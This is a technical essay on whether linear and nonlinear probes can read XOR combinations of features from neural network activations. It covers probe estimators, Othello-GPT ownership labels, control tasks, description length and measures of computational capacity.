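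A safer approach is to choose the penalty on separate validation data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried ten values of each method's settings on each of 113 data sets. Jung similarly tuned a parameter that gives least squares at 0, difference in means at 1 and the first principal component at very large values. The best values on his real data sets were between 0.2 and 2.19. For a weak XOR, the best value would probably be close to 0, because the first principal component is likely to follow one of the features.

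### Comparisons on language models

A comparison by Marks and Tegmark made difference in means popular for language models. They trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in LLaMA-2 models, partly on the city statements that Marks later used for his XOR experiments. On data unlike the training set, difference in means was about as accurate as logistic regression in the 13B and 70B models but less accurate in the 7B model. When the test data was of the same kind as the training data, they used the covariance-corrected version, which is LDA.

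The directions differed much more when Marks and Tegmark used them to change the model's answers. They added each probe's direction to the activations for false statements, or subtracted it for true ones, and measured how much the model's judgement changed. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model treated false statements like true ones, or the reverse. With probes trained on city statements, the two interventions on the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.13 and 0.19 for logistic regression, and 0.77 and 0.90 for difference in means. The gap was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, where the scores were 0.55 and 0.99 for logistic regression, and 0.58 and 0.89 for difference in means.

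Marks and Tegmark attribute the gap to a second feature whose direction isn't at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the second feature, which improves classification but moves the weights away from the truth direction. Difference in means keeps the truth direction but doesn't remove the second feature's interference. The best estimator for XOR therefore depends on the purpose. Difference in means on equal cells estimates the interaction vector itself, while LDA or logistic regression better shows whether a linear readout can obtain the XOR.

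In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on a larger scale. They tested 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models, with 144 training examples per concept. Difference in means and a logistic probe nearly tied at detecting concepts, with average AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.940. Difference in means scored 0.239 at steering the model's text towards a concept, on a scale from 0 to 2, while the probe scored 0.098.

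These ties are weak evidence that the two estimators would agree on XOR, because most published comparisons use concepts that researchers expect to be prominent and so avoid the conditions in which difference in means fails. In the three-unit example, a feature with a salience of 1 would contribute 2 to the difference-in-means score, about 30 times as much as a chance imbalance. A faint XOR fits the case described in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), which points out that difference in means relies solely on the class averages, and that logistic regression can do better when these are not what best separates the classes.

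A stable direction doesn't guarantee an accurate probe either. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) split the training topics in half in twenty different ways and compared the directions from the two halves. For English text in one model, the agreement was 0.858 for difference in means and 0.516 for logistic weights. The gap was smaller and statistically uncertain for Yoruba, and the ranking might change with another penalty or choice of layer. In the three-unit example, difference-in-means directions from two samples of 1,000 have a typical cosine of 0.83 with each other and about 0.91 with the correct direction. The probe still usually fails, because the small error lies along the two most salient features.

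Sampling error in difference in means can be much smaller for prominent concepts. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) followed 17 concepts through the layers of 29 models. He estimated that sampling error alone would leave a cosine of 0.970 between estimates of the same direction. The average cosine between the first and last layers of the stretches in which a concept took shape was only 0.285. A probe trained at one layer can therefore fail at another even if the estimator is reliable, and an XOR probe must be trained separately at each layer.

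Kantamneni and colleagues restricted a probe differently, using a *sparse autoencoder*, which re-expresses activations as many features, most of them inactive at any one time. They kept up to 128 of these features, choosing those whose averages differed most between the classes, and trained logistic regression on them. These probes did not consistently outperform ordinary ones when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. The selection step would be risky with an XOR label. When all four cells have the same number of examples, a feature that responds only to colour has the same average in both classes, so the procedure should pick features that respond to combinations. Chance imbalances between the cells could cause it to select colour and shape features as well.

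AxBench and Kantamneni and colleagues both report AUROC. On an additive representation with equal-sized cells, every linear probe has an AUROC of 50% for XOR, even the OR rule, which reaches 75% accuracy. The scores of the XOR-true cells and those of the XOR-false cells are symmetric around the same midpoint, so a random true example outranks a random false one half the time. An AUROC above 50% on equal-sized cells is therefore evidence of an interaction, unless it is due to chance.

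### More dimensions than examples

Marks trained his probes on 2,400 statements, each with 5,120 activations. With so few examples for so many dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost any labels. In 1965, Thomas Cover counted the ways of labelling n points in d dimensions that a linear threshold can reproduce. If the points are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignment, the number is

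2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)],

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n−1. For four points in a plane this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings, as before. In 5,120 dimensions, a probe can reproduce every labelling of up to 5,121 points and half the labellings of 10,242. At 11,000 points, the share is below one in a trillion.

A perfect score on the 2,400 training statements would therefore not be evidence of an XOR, because a probe could have reached it even with random labels. Only accuracy on new examples can show whether the probe has found a real pattern. Jung describes an extreme form of this overfitting in data on 2,530 genes from 56 patients, each with one of four types of lung cancer. Fully supervised directions mapped all patients with the same type to a single point, which erased every other difference between them.

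Even test accuracy can mislead if the test data repeat words from the training data. Li and Subramani trained linear probes to identify the base form of a word, such as "walk" for "walked". In English, accuracy in the early layers was between 80% and 100%. But when they gave every word form a random label, the probes predicted the random labels about as well. The high accuracy therefore mostly came from memorising words that occurred in both the training and the test data.

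The city statements have a similar problem with the opposite effect. Each statement has a twin that differs only in the word "not", so one twin is true and the other false. If a random split ignores the pairs, about 80% of the test statements have their twin in the training set. A probe that memorised only the city and country would give each of these its twin's label, which is wrong, and would be right on about half of the rest, for a score of about 10%. This kind of dependence explains why some probes on Marks's shuffled model scored below 50%. Marks noted that any accidental pattern in the training set, such as too many true statements about India, reappears in reverse in the test set, because it is absent from the data as a whole.

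For the XOR of "Alice" and "not", a probe that memorised the cities would score lower, because Marks gave both twins the same name, which makes their XORs opposite. Leakage between the sets therefore can't explain the near-perfect result on the trained model. But it could have lowered the shuffled model's XOR score, which makes that control somewhat less convincing.

The solution is to keep related examples in the same set. *Beyond Accuracy* used 250 mathematics problems in eleven languages and put every translation of a problem in the same set. It also repeated the procedure with shuffled labels to measure chance performance. For XOR, the best design would use every city statement in all four versions (each name, with and without "not") and keep the four in the same set. Training a probe on 1,200 city statements, each in four versions, would then give exactly 1,200 examples in every cell.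 This would remove the chance imbalances that make difference in means fail, as well as the reversed patterns in the test set.

### Measuring the cost of learning

A *learning curve* plots a probe's accuracy against the number of training examples, so it shows how many examples the probe needed, which accuracy after training alone does not. Kantamneni and colleagues, for instance, used training sets of 20 different sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples.

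A simple model suggests what such a curve would add for XOR. Suppose each class mean lies Δ noise standard deviations from the midpoint, the noise is equal in all D dimensions, and *a* and *b* don't interfere. With n examples, the accuracy of difference in means is about

Φ(Δ² / √(Δ² + D/n)).

As n grows, this approaches Φ(Δ), the accuracy of the ideal probe. The term D/n is the cost of having to estimate the direction. Here are the curves for an XOR with Δ = 3.6, the value for 5,120 units in the earlier table, and a feature twice as salient:

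| Training examples | Feature (Δ = 7.2) | XOR (Δ = 3.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.4% | 71% |
| 40 | 99.99% | 86% |
| 160 | 100% | 97.2% |
| 640 | 100% | 99.75% |
| 2,400 | 100% | 99.95% |

At 2,400 examples the two are almost indistinguishable, but at smaller sample sizes the XOR needs about 16 times as many examples to reach a similar accuracy. The probe also doesn't need a good estimate of the direction. With 160 examples, it is 97% accurate even though its weights are 58° from the correct direction. Jung proves more generally that when data has many dimensions and few examples, the estimated direction can remain wrong but still classify well if the signal is strong enough.

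*Minimum description length* summarises the curve in one number. Jorma Rissanen introduced the principle in 1978. According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), it holds that the best explanation of data is the one that allows the shortest description of them. Voita and Titov (2020) applied it to probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. The easier the labels are to learn from the representations, the fewer bits this takes.

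*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) describes two ways to calculate the length. The *variational* code adds the probe's log loss to the number of bits needed to describe its weights. In the *online* code, the sender transmits a first block of labels at one bit each, and the sender and receiver both train the same probe on it. Each label in the next block then takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe assigned to the correct label. After each block, both retrain the probe on everything sent so far.

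If 2,400 labels are split into blocks that end at labels 10, 40, 160, 640 and 2,400, and a probe's confidence always equals its accuracy in the table above, the feature's labels take about 14 bits to describe and the XOR's take about 239. Without a probe, either set would take 2,400 bits. The XOR needs about 17 times as many bits as the feature, although their final accuracies differ by only 0.05 percentage points. Comparing the XOR with its two features in this way would measure how much less accessible the XOR is, even when all three probes are nearly perfect.

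Voita and Titov found description length more stable than accuracy, and *EigenNoise* (2022) adopted it partly because it depends less on random starting weights and on the probe's settings. But description length still depends on the regularisation penalty. The default logistic probe on the three-unit example gets every answer right with a confidence of 84%, which gives a description length of 0.26 bits per label. A weaker penalty would raise the confidence and bring the description length close to zero. If researchers use different penalties, their description lengths for the same XOR aren't comparable.

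*Usable information* describes the end of the learning curve rather than the whole curve. It is the number of bits per label by which the best probe of a given type reduces log loss, compared with the best prediction that ignores the representation. When the classes are equally common, that prediction has a log loss of 1 bit per label. On an additive representation with equal cells, the best linear probe gives the same output for every input. Its log loss is also 1 bit, so the usable information about XOR is zero for linear probes.

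An OR rule and an interaction with ε/σ ≈ 0.67 both give 75% accuracy, but measuring usable information can distinguish them. The interaction provides about 0.27 bits. The amount of usable information depends on which probes are allowed. For example, a probe that can multiply its readings of *a* and *b* would obtain the full bit from a noise-free additive representation.

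## Can a failed XOR probe hide a usable representation?

A linear probe can fail on an XOR label even when the representation contains everything needed to compute it. Researchers studying Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, encountered this problem without knowing that their label was an XOR.

### Black discs and "my" discs

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move flips the opponent's discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on lists of moves from 20 million random games. The network had to predict legal next moves and was never given the board. Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square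 as empty, black or white. Linear probes did poorly, but probes with one hidden layer of ReLU units did well. The researchers concluded that if the network represented the board, the representation did not have a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the network and changed the label. They called each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. Here are the error rates at each probe's best layer:

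| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | – | 0.4% |

The colour of a disc depends on who owns it and whose turn it is:

| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| "Mine" | Black | White |
| "Yours" | White | Black |

Let *a* be 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move, and *b* be 1 if white is to move. The disc is then black exactly when *a* XOR *b* is 1. Computing this XOR would help the network little, because the rules are the same for both players. If every disc changes colour, black's legal moves become white's.

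The size of the error fits this explanation. According to Li and colleagues, always answering "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the squares. (A footnote in their paper gives 47%, but a game starts with four discs and gains one per move, so the average position has about 34 discs on 64 squares.) A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong about 26.5% of the squares. The linear probes were only a little better than that. An OR rule would have cut the error to about 13%, but training with cross-entropy, the form of logistic loss for three or more classes, does not favour an OR rule when the four cells are equally common. The small advantage over random guessing may come only from whose turn it is, since the player who has just moved has also just flipped some discs and so tends to have more discs on the board.

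In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes how he found the better label. One unit in the network seemed to detect a white disc on one square and a black disc on another at odd moves, and the same pattern with the colours swapped at even moves. He then trained a linear probe for disc colour on odd moves only. It was nearly perfect on those moves and worked reasonably well on even moves once he reversed its answers.

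The same method could work for other labels. If a researcher suspects that some feature *b* interferes with a label, they can train one probe where *b* is absent and another where it is present, then compare the probes' weight directions. If the directions are the same, the original label is a good one. If they are opposite, the label's XOR with *b* is better. If they are unrelated, the representation contains an interaction, and a linear probe can usually read both labels from the combined data. It is hard to know which *b* to suspect. Ten candidate features give 1,023 combinations to XOR with the label, and after trying many of them, a researcher would need fresh data to confirm the best one.

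Whether a move has just flipped a disc is also an XOR, of the disc's colour before and after the move. Yet Nanda and colleagues' linear probes could detect flips with an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of up to 97%. The ownership labels may explain this. A flipped disc is "yours" both before and after the move, because the disc changes hands and the turn passes to the other player. Every other disc switches between "mine" and "yours". Of the four possible combinations, "mine" both times therefore never occurs, so a threshold on the sum of the two ownership labels is enough to separate flipped discs from the rest.

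Nanda and colleagues warn, based on their result, that a label that seems sensible to a person may not fit the model's representation. They imagine a neuron whose activity is the square of the distance between two objects. It represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law of gravity. "Mine" and "yours" may not fully describe Othello-GPT's representation either. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* reports that the separate linear probes for all the squares can be rebuilt from one set of vectors for squares, another for colours, and a matrix that combines them.

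### Two features in one dimension

Relabelling helped because ownership had a linear direction of its own. Some codes have no such direction for any of the features they carry. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the simplest example. Two independent features, each present with probability p, share a single unit with activity

h = a − b.

One feature pushes the unit up and the other pushes it down. A ReLU decoder reads *a* as relu(h) and *b* as relu(−h):

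| Cell | Share at p = 0.1 | h | relu(h) | relu(−h) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 81% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 9% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 9% | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder is wrong about *a* only when both features are present and cancel out, which happens with probability p². Dividing this squared error by the variance of *a*, which is p(1 − p), gives

R² = 1 − p/(1 − p).

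At p = 0.1 this is 0.89, and it approaches 1 as the features get rarer. The best linear prediction of *a* has an R² of ½ at every p. The variance of h is twice that of *a*, since *b* contributes as much to it as *a* does, and a linear probe has no way to remove *b*'s half. (If p is above one third, the features cancel out so often that the linear prediction is the better of the two.)

Shi and colleagues conclude that a low linear-probe score need not mean that a feature is absent. But the score is low only because it is an R². The best linear prediction is p + h/2. At p = 0.1, this gives 0.6 in cell 10 and at most 0.1 in the other cells. With a threshold of ½, it classifies *a* correctly 99% of the time, so a researcher who reported accuracy would not have noticed a failure.

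The linear probe fails on the XOR of the two features. The two cells where XOR is true are at 1 and −1, and the two where it is false are both at 0. The correlation between h and the XOR is therefore zero at every p, so the linear R² is 0. The best threshold scores 75% when the cells are equally common. But the last column of the table equals the XOR, without error, at every p. This code preserves the XOR exactly but not the features, because no decoder can tell "both" from "neither". A next layer could use the XOR with only two ReLU units.

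An XOR probe can also fail because the representation does not determine the XOR. In another of Shi and colleagues' examples, three features have directions 120° apart in a plane. ReLU readouts recover any one feature exactly if it is the only one present, but when all three are present with equal strength, they add up to zero, the same as when none is present. The three-way XOR is true when all three are present and false when none is, so even an unlimited decoder could not recover it from this code.

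Shi and colleagues therefore separate the claim that a representation encodes a feature from the claim that a stated class of decoders can read it accurately. A failed linear probe is evidence only against the claim that linear decoders can read the feature accurately. The gap between decoders also grows with the number of features present at once. A single linear map needs a width that grows roughly as k² to recover every combination of up to k features, while decoders that search for the sparsest explanation of the activity need a width roughly proportional to k. A single network layer usually can't perform such a search, so the next layer may be unable to use a representation that this kind of decoder can read.

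### Why a nonlinear probe doesn't settle the matter

The obvious response to a failed linear probe is to try a nonlinear one. With an XOR label, this hardly tests the representation at all, because

*a* XOR *b* = relu(a + b) − 2·relu(a + b − 1).

When neither feature is present, both terms are zero. When one is present, the first term is 1 and the second is zero. When both are present, the result is 2 − 2 = 0. A probe with two hidden units can therefore compute the XOR itself and score 100% on an additive representation, as long as *a* and *b* are readable.

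Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probes for Othello-GPT read "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour" and then XORed the two. He reports that Chris Olah had predicted beforehand that the nonlinear probe was doing computation on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, an author of both Othello papers, had thought the representation was genuinely nonlinear. The success of the "mine" and "yours" labels supports Olah's prediction. It doesn't prove what the nonlinear probe computed, although a probe that must combine two readings would naturally make more errors (1.3%) than one that needs a single reading (0.4%).

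To check whether their nonlinear probes were doing too much of the computation themselves, Li and colleagues trained the same probes on a network with random weights. The error rates were between 25.4% and 26.4%, about what guessing colours at random would give. The probes evidently couldn't compute the position from the moves, so the trained network must have done most of that computation. But this control can't detect a probe that does only the last step, XORing ownership with the turn. Ownership isn't readable in a random network, so even a probe that can compute the XOR would lack one of its inputs.

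A nonlinear probe's failure is more informative than its success. If a probe with enough hidden units and data can't learn the XOR, it probably can't recover both features. With a linear probe, success is more informative, because the probe can classify all four combinations of feature values correctly only if the representation contains an interaction between the features. A linear probe can fail even when both features are perfectly readable.

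### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a more general way to find out how much of a probe's accuracy is its own work. For part-of-speech tagging, their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45 and keeps that tag wherever the word appears. The representation can't have learned these tags in advance, so a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its tag. These are their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with selectivity as the difference between the two accuracies:

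| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so its high accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units restored much of the selectivity. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is the most popular way to restrain such probes, but it did not reliably help.

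Hewitt and Liang also found errors suggesting that a probe was combining features itself. Their nonlinear probe often mistook singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company name, for plural names. They suspect that it had picked up separate signals for "proper noun" and "plural" and joined them. In Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt compares such mistakes to crediting a camera with learning to classify images because someone can train a network to label its pictures. He and Liang did not reject nonlinear probes altogether, though. On the harder task of finding each word's parent in a sentence's grammatical structure, a nonlinear probe got 92.3% and a simpler one got 89.0%. They took the gap as a sign that some of the information was not available to the simpler probe.

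### How powerful should a probe be?

The strongest opposition came from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a representation and a label, which is the number of bits by which the representation reduces uncertainty about the label. Any probe gives a lower bound on this number, and a better probe gives a tighter one, so they argue that researchers should use the best probe they can train. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a successful probe shows that the representation encodes the structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a false dichotomy, because the two do not differ in terms of information.

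They also object to the control task. Its ideal solution is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising, since people must memorise a great deal to know a language.

They prove that, under their definition, activations contain the same information about syntax as the sentence does, provided no two sentences produce exactly the same activations. We would then learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network. *Pareto Probing* (2020), which also has Pimentel as first author, agrees that we learn nothing about representations by optimising performance alone, and proposes weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

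In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) argued that Hewitt and Liang's distinction holds even in terms of information. They also found that control tasks select much the same probes as Pimentel and colleagues' alternative, *control functions*. A control function discards part of the representation, and the *gain* is how much information about the label is lost. The language model BERT left 0.23 of the 3.61 bits of uncertainty about English parts of speech, and a control that kept only a fixed vector for each word left 0.39, so the gain from context was just 0.16 bits.

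Maximum information is the wrong target for an XOR probe because information alone cannot distinguish four cells that form a flat square from four that form a tetrahedron. If the control function keeps only the linear readings of *a* and *b*, and these readings are accurate, they determine the XOR completely, so the gain is zero for both shapes.

Pimentel and colleagues accept that format matters, acknowledging that simple probes may show whether later stages can easily use the information. They call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction" but do not supply one. Description length and usable information are two attempts to define it. On this view, a linear probe for XOR tests whether a single unit in the next layer could receive the XOR as its input. If the probe fails but *a* and *b* are readable, a layer of two ReLU units would make the XOR linearly readable.

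### Controls that suit an XOR label

High selectivity doesn't show that a representation encodes an XOR, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats it as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property being probed. Selectivity depends on how many arbitrary labels a probe can memorise from a layer, not on whether the probe or the network computed the XOR. Suppose a researcher gives each city in a set of statements a random label and trains the two-unit probe on those labels. If the layer has only a few units, the probe can't memorise labels for 1,500 cities and should score close to 50%. It scores 100% on the XOR, so its selectivity is about 50 points, even though the probe computed the whole XOR itself. In a layer of 5,120 units, even a linear probe can usually fit 1,500 random labels, so the same two-unit probe could have a selectivity near zero. Hewitt and Liang's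 remedy of using ten hidden units still lets the probe compute the XOR, which takes only two.

Giving random labels to the four cells instead is no better, since any such labelling is another of the 16 Boolean functions. Both the two-unit probe and a linear probe on a tetrahedron can learn all 16, so both have zero selectivity, even though the linear probe's success is evidence of an interaction.

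*Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions whether accuracy on random labels is due to the probe alone. The paper probes a language model by prompting it instead of fitting a separate classifier to its activations. It reports 74.5% accuracy on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real ones. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, the method would be the least selective of the probes compared, but another of the paper's tests suggested the opposite.

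The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only how early a state occurs. The paper adapts the control to test for this in two ways. One version gives all states at the same position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers of interest did better than the second control, with AUROC higher by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

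The shuffling control would not work for XOR if copied directly. Every example in a cell has the same label, so shuffling within cells changes nothing. Shuffling among all examples with the same value of *a* breaks the link with *b*, but it lowers the baseline to 50% when the cells are equally common. The OR rule scores 75% on those cells, so it beats the baseline by 25 points without any interaction between *a* and *b*.

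The suspicion to test here is that the probe would do just as well without the interaction, so the most direct control is to remove it. With the features coded as ±1, subtracting ab·v/4 from every activation vector, where v is the interaction vector, makes the cell averages exactly additive. In the three-unit layer of the first table, h₃ changes from 0, 0, 0 and 2 to −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so each feature now adds 1. Retraining each probe on the altered activations gives:

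| Probe | Original activations | Interaction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | At most 75% |
| Two ReLU units | 100% | 100% |

The accuracy lost after the subtraction is the part that depends on the interaction. In real data, the researcher would have to estimate v from the training examples alone. The subtraction also doesn't remove any differences between cells in the shape of the noise, which a nonlinear probe could exploit.

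None of these controls would have helped with Othello-GPT, because they test whether a probe's high accuracy is evidence of a representation, and the linear probes for black and white had failed. The better label came from looking at what one of the network's units responded to.

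## Does success on XOR predict success on other tasks?

Engineers who test a device on XOR rarely need the XOR itself. They take a high score as a sign that the device would be good at other tasks too. Two binary features allow a complete check of this idea, because there are only seven *dichotomies* of the four cells, meaning ways to divide them into two classes. The table compares three noise-free representations, with the features coded as ±1 and equally common cells. It gives the best accuracy that any linear rule can reach on each dichotomy:

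| Dichotomy | Only *ab* | *a* and *b* | *a*, *b* and *ab* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue or green | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Square or diamond | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| XOR | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Blue squares against the rest | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Blue diamonds against the rest | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Green squares against the rest | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Green diamonds against the rest | 75% | 100% | 100% |
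| Average | 71% | 96% | 100% |
| Dichotomies without error | 1 | 6 | 7 |

An XOR test would rank a representation that contains only *ab* above one that contains *a* and *b*, although the second is better for every other task. The second's advantage is even larger if later stages are nonlinear, because they can compute the XOR from *a* and *b*, but nothing can recover the colour from *ab* alone. A network trained only to output XOR could easily end up representing only *ab*, since its last layer needs just that one number.

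### Parity of three or more bits

With a third feature, *c*, which is +1 for large pictures and −1 for small ones, there are eight cells, and a function of the three features can contain eight terms: a constant, *a*, *b*, *c*, *ab*, *ac*, *bc* and *abc*. If a representation contains all of these except *abc*, the XOR of any two features is readable, but the parity of all three, which is true when an odd number of them are present, is not.

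The proof extends the earlier argument about signed margins. With ±1 coding, parity depends only on the sign of *abc*, so a probe's signed margin in each cell is its output multiplied by *abc*. Each term in the output averages to zero over the eight cells when multiplied by *abc*, so the eight margins add up to zero and cannot all be positive. A probe can still get any seven cells right, for an accuracy of 87.5%.

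Of the 127 dichotomies of the eight cells, parity is the only one that a linear probe cannot make from this representation. For any other labelling, the condition that rules out parity becomes a sum in which some margins are added and others subtracted, so it can hold when every margin is positive. Perfect scores on the other 126 dichotomies, including every pairwise XOR, would therefore not predict success on parity.

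Three-bit parity has a baseline of 75%, just as XOR does, if *a*, *b* and *c are individually readable*, because the rule "at most one feature is present" is right in six of the eight cells. The number of dimensions needed grows quickly beyond pairs. With ten features, 55 dimensions are enough to hold every feature and every pairwise product, whereas all possible functions of the ten features require 1,023.

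### Averaging over dichotomies

Neuroscientists often replace the score on one dichotomy with *shattering dimensionality*, which usually means a linear classifier's average accuracy over many dichotomies. *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (2015) describes an older definition, the logarithm of the largest number of binary classifications that can be implemented. *Effective learning is accompanied by high dimensional and efficient representations* (2017) uses the average accuracy. It trains a linear support vector machine on each of the 2ⁿ − 2 ways to assign *n* conditions to two named classes and tests each classifier on held-out data.

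The averages in the table above, 71%, 96% and 100%, rank the three representations more sensibly than XOR accuracy alone does. But the scale is misleading, because a classifier that ignores the activity and always answers "no" averages 64%. It is right 75% of the time on the four dichotomies that single out one cell and 50% of the time on the others. Giving both classes equal weight would lower that average to 50%.

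An average can also hide a failure. The eight-cell representation without *abc* averages 99.9%, but it can't support parity. With more conditions, researchers have to sample dichotomies. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2024) evaluates recordings from macaque visual cortex using 300 random divisions of a space of object sizes, positions and angles. A sample of that size would probably miss any particular dichotomy, including parity.

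Random dichotomies also give much more weight to complicated functions than most real tasks would. Six binary features have 64 possible combinations of values, and a function of them can contain 64 terms. In a random dichotomy, each term contributes 1/64 of the function on average, measured by its squared coefficient. Single features and pairs together contribute 21/64, about a third, and terms with three or more features contribute 42/64. A representation that makes every feature and every pairwise XOR readable could therefore have a mediocre average across random dichotomies, even if it were ideal for the tasks an animal or network faces. *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* likewise distinguishes the ability to discriminate many classes from the ability to generalise, and argues that a flexible representation needs both.

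### Adding up what a system can compute

Researchers in reservoir computing more often use *information processing capacity*. It adds up how well a linear readout can reconstruct each function in an orthogonal set, meaning a set in which the average product of any two different functions is zero. Benavoli, Binder and Chen (2026), in *Efficiently and Reliably Measuring Information Processing Capacity in Dynamical Systems via Kernels*, define the capacity for one target function *y* as

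C = 1 − (smallest possible sum of squared errors) / (sum of *y*²).

This is the R² of the best linear readout, so it runs from 0 to 1. For two ±1 features, the targets are *a*, *b* and *ab*. The three representations in the first table have total capacities of 1, 2 and 3.

A system's total capacity can never exceed its number of independent readings. *Insight into Delay Based Reservoir Computing via Eigenvalue Analysis* (2020) explains that a linear readout combines the columns of a state matrix, so it can approximate only as many independent targets as there are independent columns. A system that uses its units for one function has less capacity for others. *Memory–Non-Linearity Trade-Off in Distance-Based Delay Networks* describes the individual capacities as measures of separate computing properties, so the full list is more useful than their sum.

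Total capacity alone wouldn't predict performance on XOR. A representation of *a* and *b* has a capacity of 2, as does a representation of *a* and *ab*. Each supports six dichotomies, but the first fails on XOR and the second fails on *b* (shape). Benavoli and colleagues give a similar example of two reservoirs with equal total capacity, one nearly linear and the other so nonlinear that it retains its input poorly.

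In a reservoir, the features are the inputs at different times. If the inputs are random and equal to ±1, the product of the current and previous inputs belongs to the orthogonal set, and its sign gives their XOR. The popular delayed-XOR benchmark therefore tests only one term of the total.

For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the set consists of products of Legendre polynomials, a standard family of orthogonal polynomials, applied to inputs at different delays. The set is infinite, so researchers have to impose a cutoff. With 20 delays, it contains 20,030,010 functions of degree 10. *Neuromorphic Computing Based on Parametrically-Driven Oscillators and Frequency Combs* (2026) limits the total degree to 11, the delay to 25 steps and each product to three different delays, which still leaves 447,161 functions.

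Although cutoffs make the total too low, short recordings can make it too high. A readout with 100 units and 100,000 time steps, the length used in *Information Processing Capacity of Spin-Based Quantum Reservoir Computing Systems* (2020), will fit an unrelated target with an R² of about 0.001 by chance. Over 447,161 targets, these chance fits add up to 447, more than four times the true maximum of 100. Researchers usually discard capacities below a significance threshold, but at the customary significance level of 0.0001, about 45 of these targets would still pass by chance. They usually double the threshold to be safe, but Benavoli and colleagues call this heuristic and point out that it doesn't correct for the number of tests.

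Stopping the calculation early can make the total too low, even for functions below the chosen cutoff. *Gaussian states of continuous-variable quantum systems provide universal and versatile reservoir computing* (2020) calculates capacities in batches, ordered by delay, until a whole batch contributes nothing. It reports that useful functions tend to come early in this order. Benavoli and colleagues object that such orderings are arbitrary and that a system may be better at some later function. They instead use a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two input histories. The kernel implicitly covers polynomials of every degree, so they don't have to list the functions. This method also allows a single significance test for the difference between two systems.

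The orthogonal set also depends on the distribution of the inputs and usually requires them to be independent. So a total measured on random noise may not predict performance on speech or weather data, where successive inputs are related.

### Delayed XOR needs memory

A device can fail at delayed XOR, where one of the two bits is an earlier input, because it lacks either memory or nonlinearity. If it is nonlinear but has no memory, its state depends only on the current bit, so no readout can beat 50%. If it remembers both bits but responds linearly, its representation is additive, and a readout trained with squared loss can also score about 50%. Researchers can tell these failures apart by training another readout to recall the earlier bit.

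The same resources often have to serve both purposes. In *Gell-Mann-Low criticality in neural networks*, Tiberi, Stapmanns and colleagues (2021) studied a simulated sheet of neural activity that was close to linear on large scales and nonlinear on smaller ones. They encoded three bits in short waves and trained linear readouts for parity on longer waves only, so the nonlinear dynamics had to combine the bits and move the result into the longer waves. Training succeeded, but accuracy declined as the input faded. In a separate memory test, making the dynamics more nonlinear lowered accuracy by a roughly constant factor without making it decline faster.

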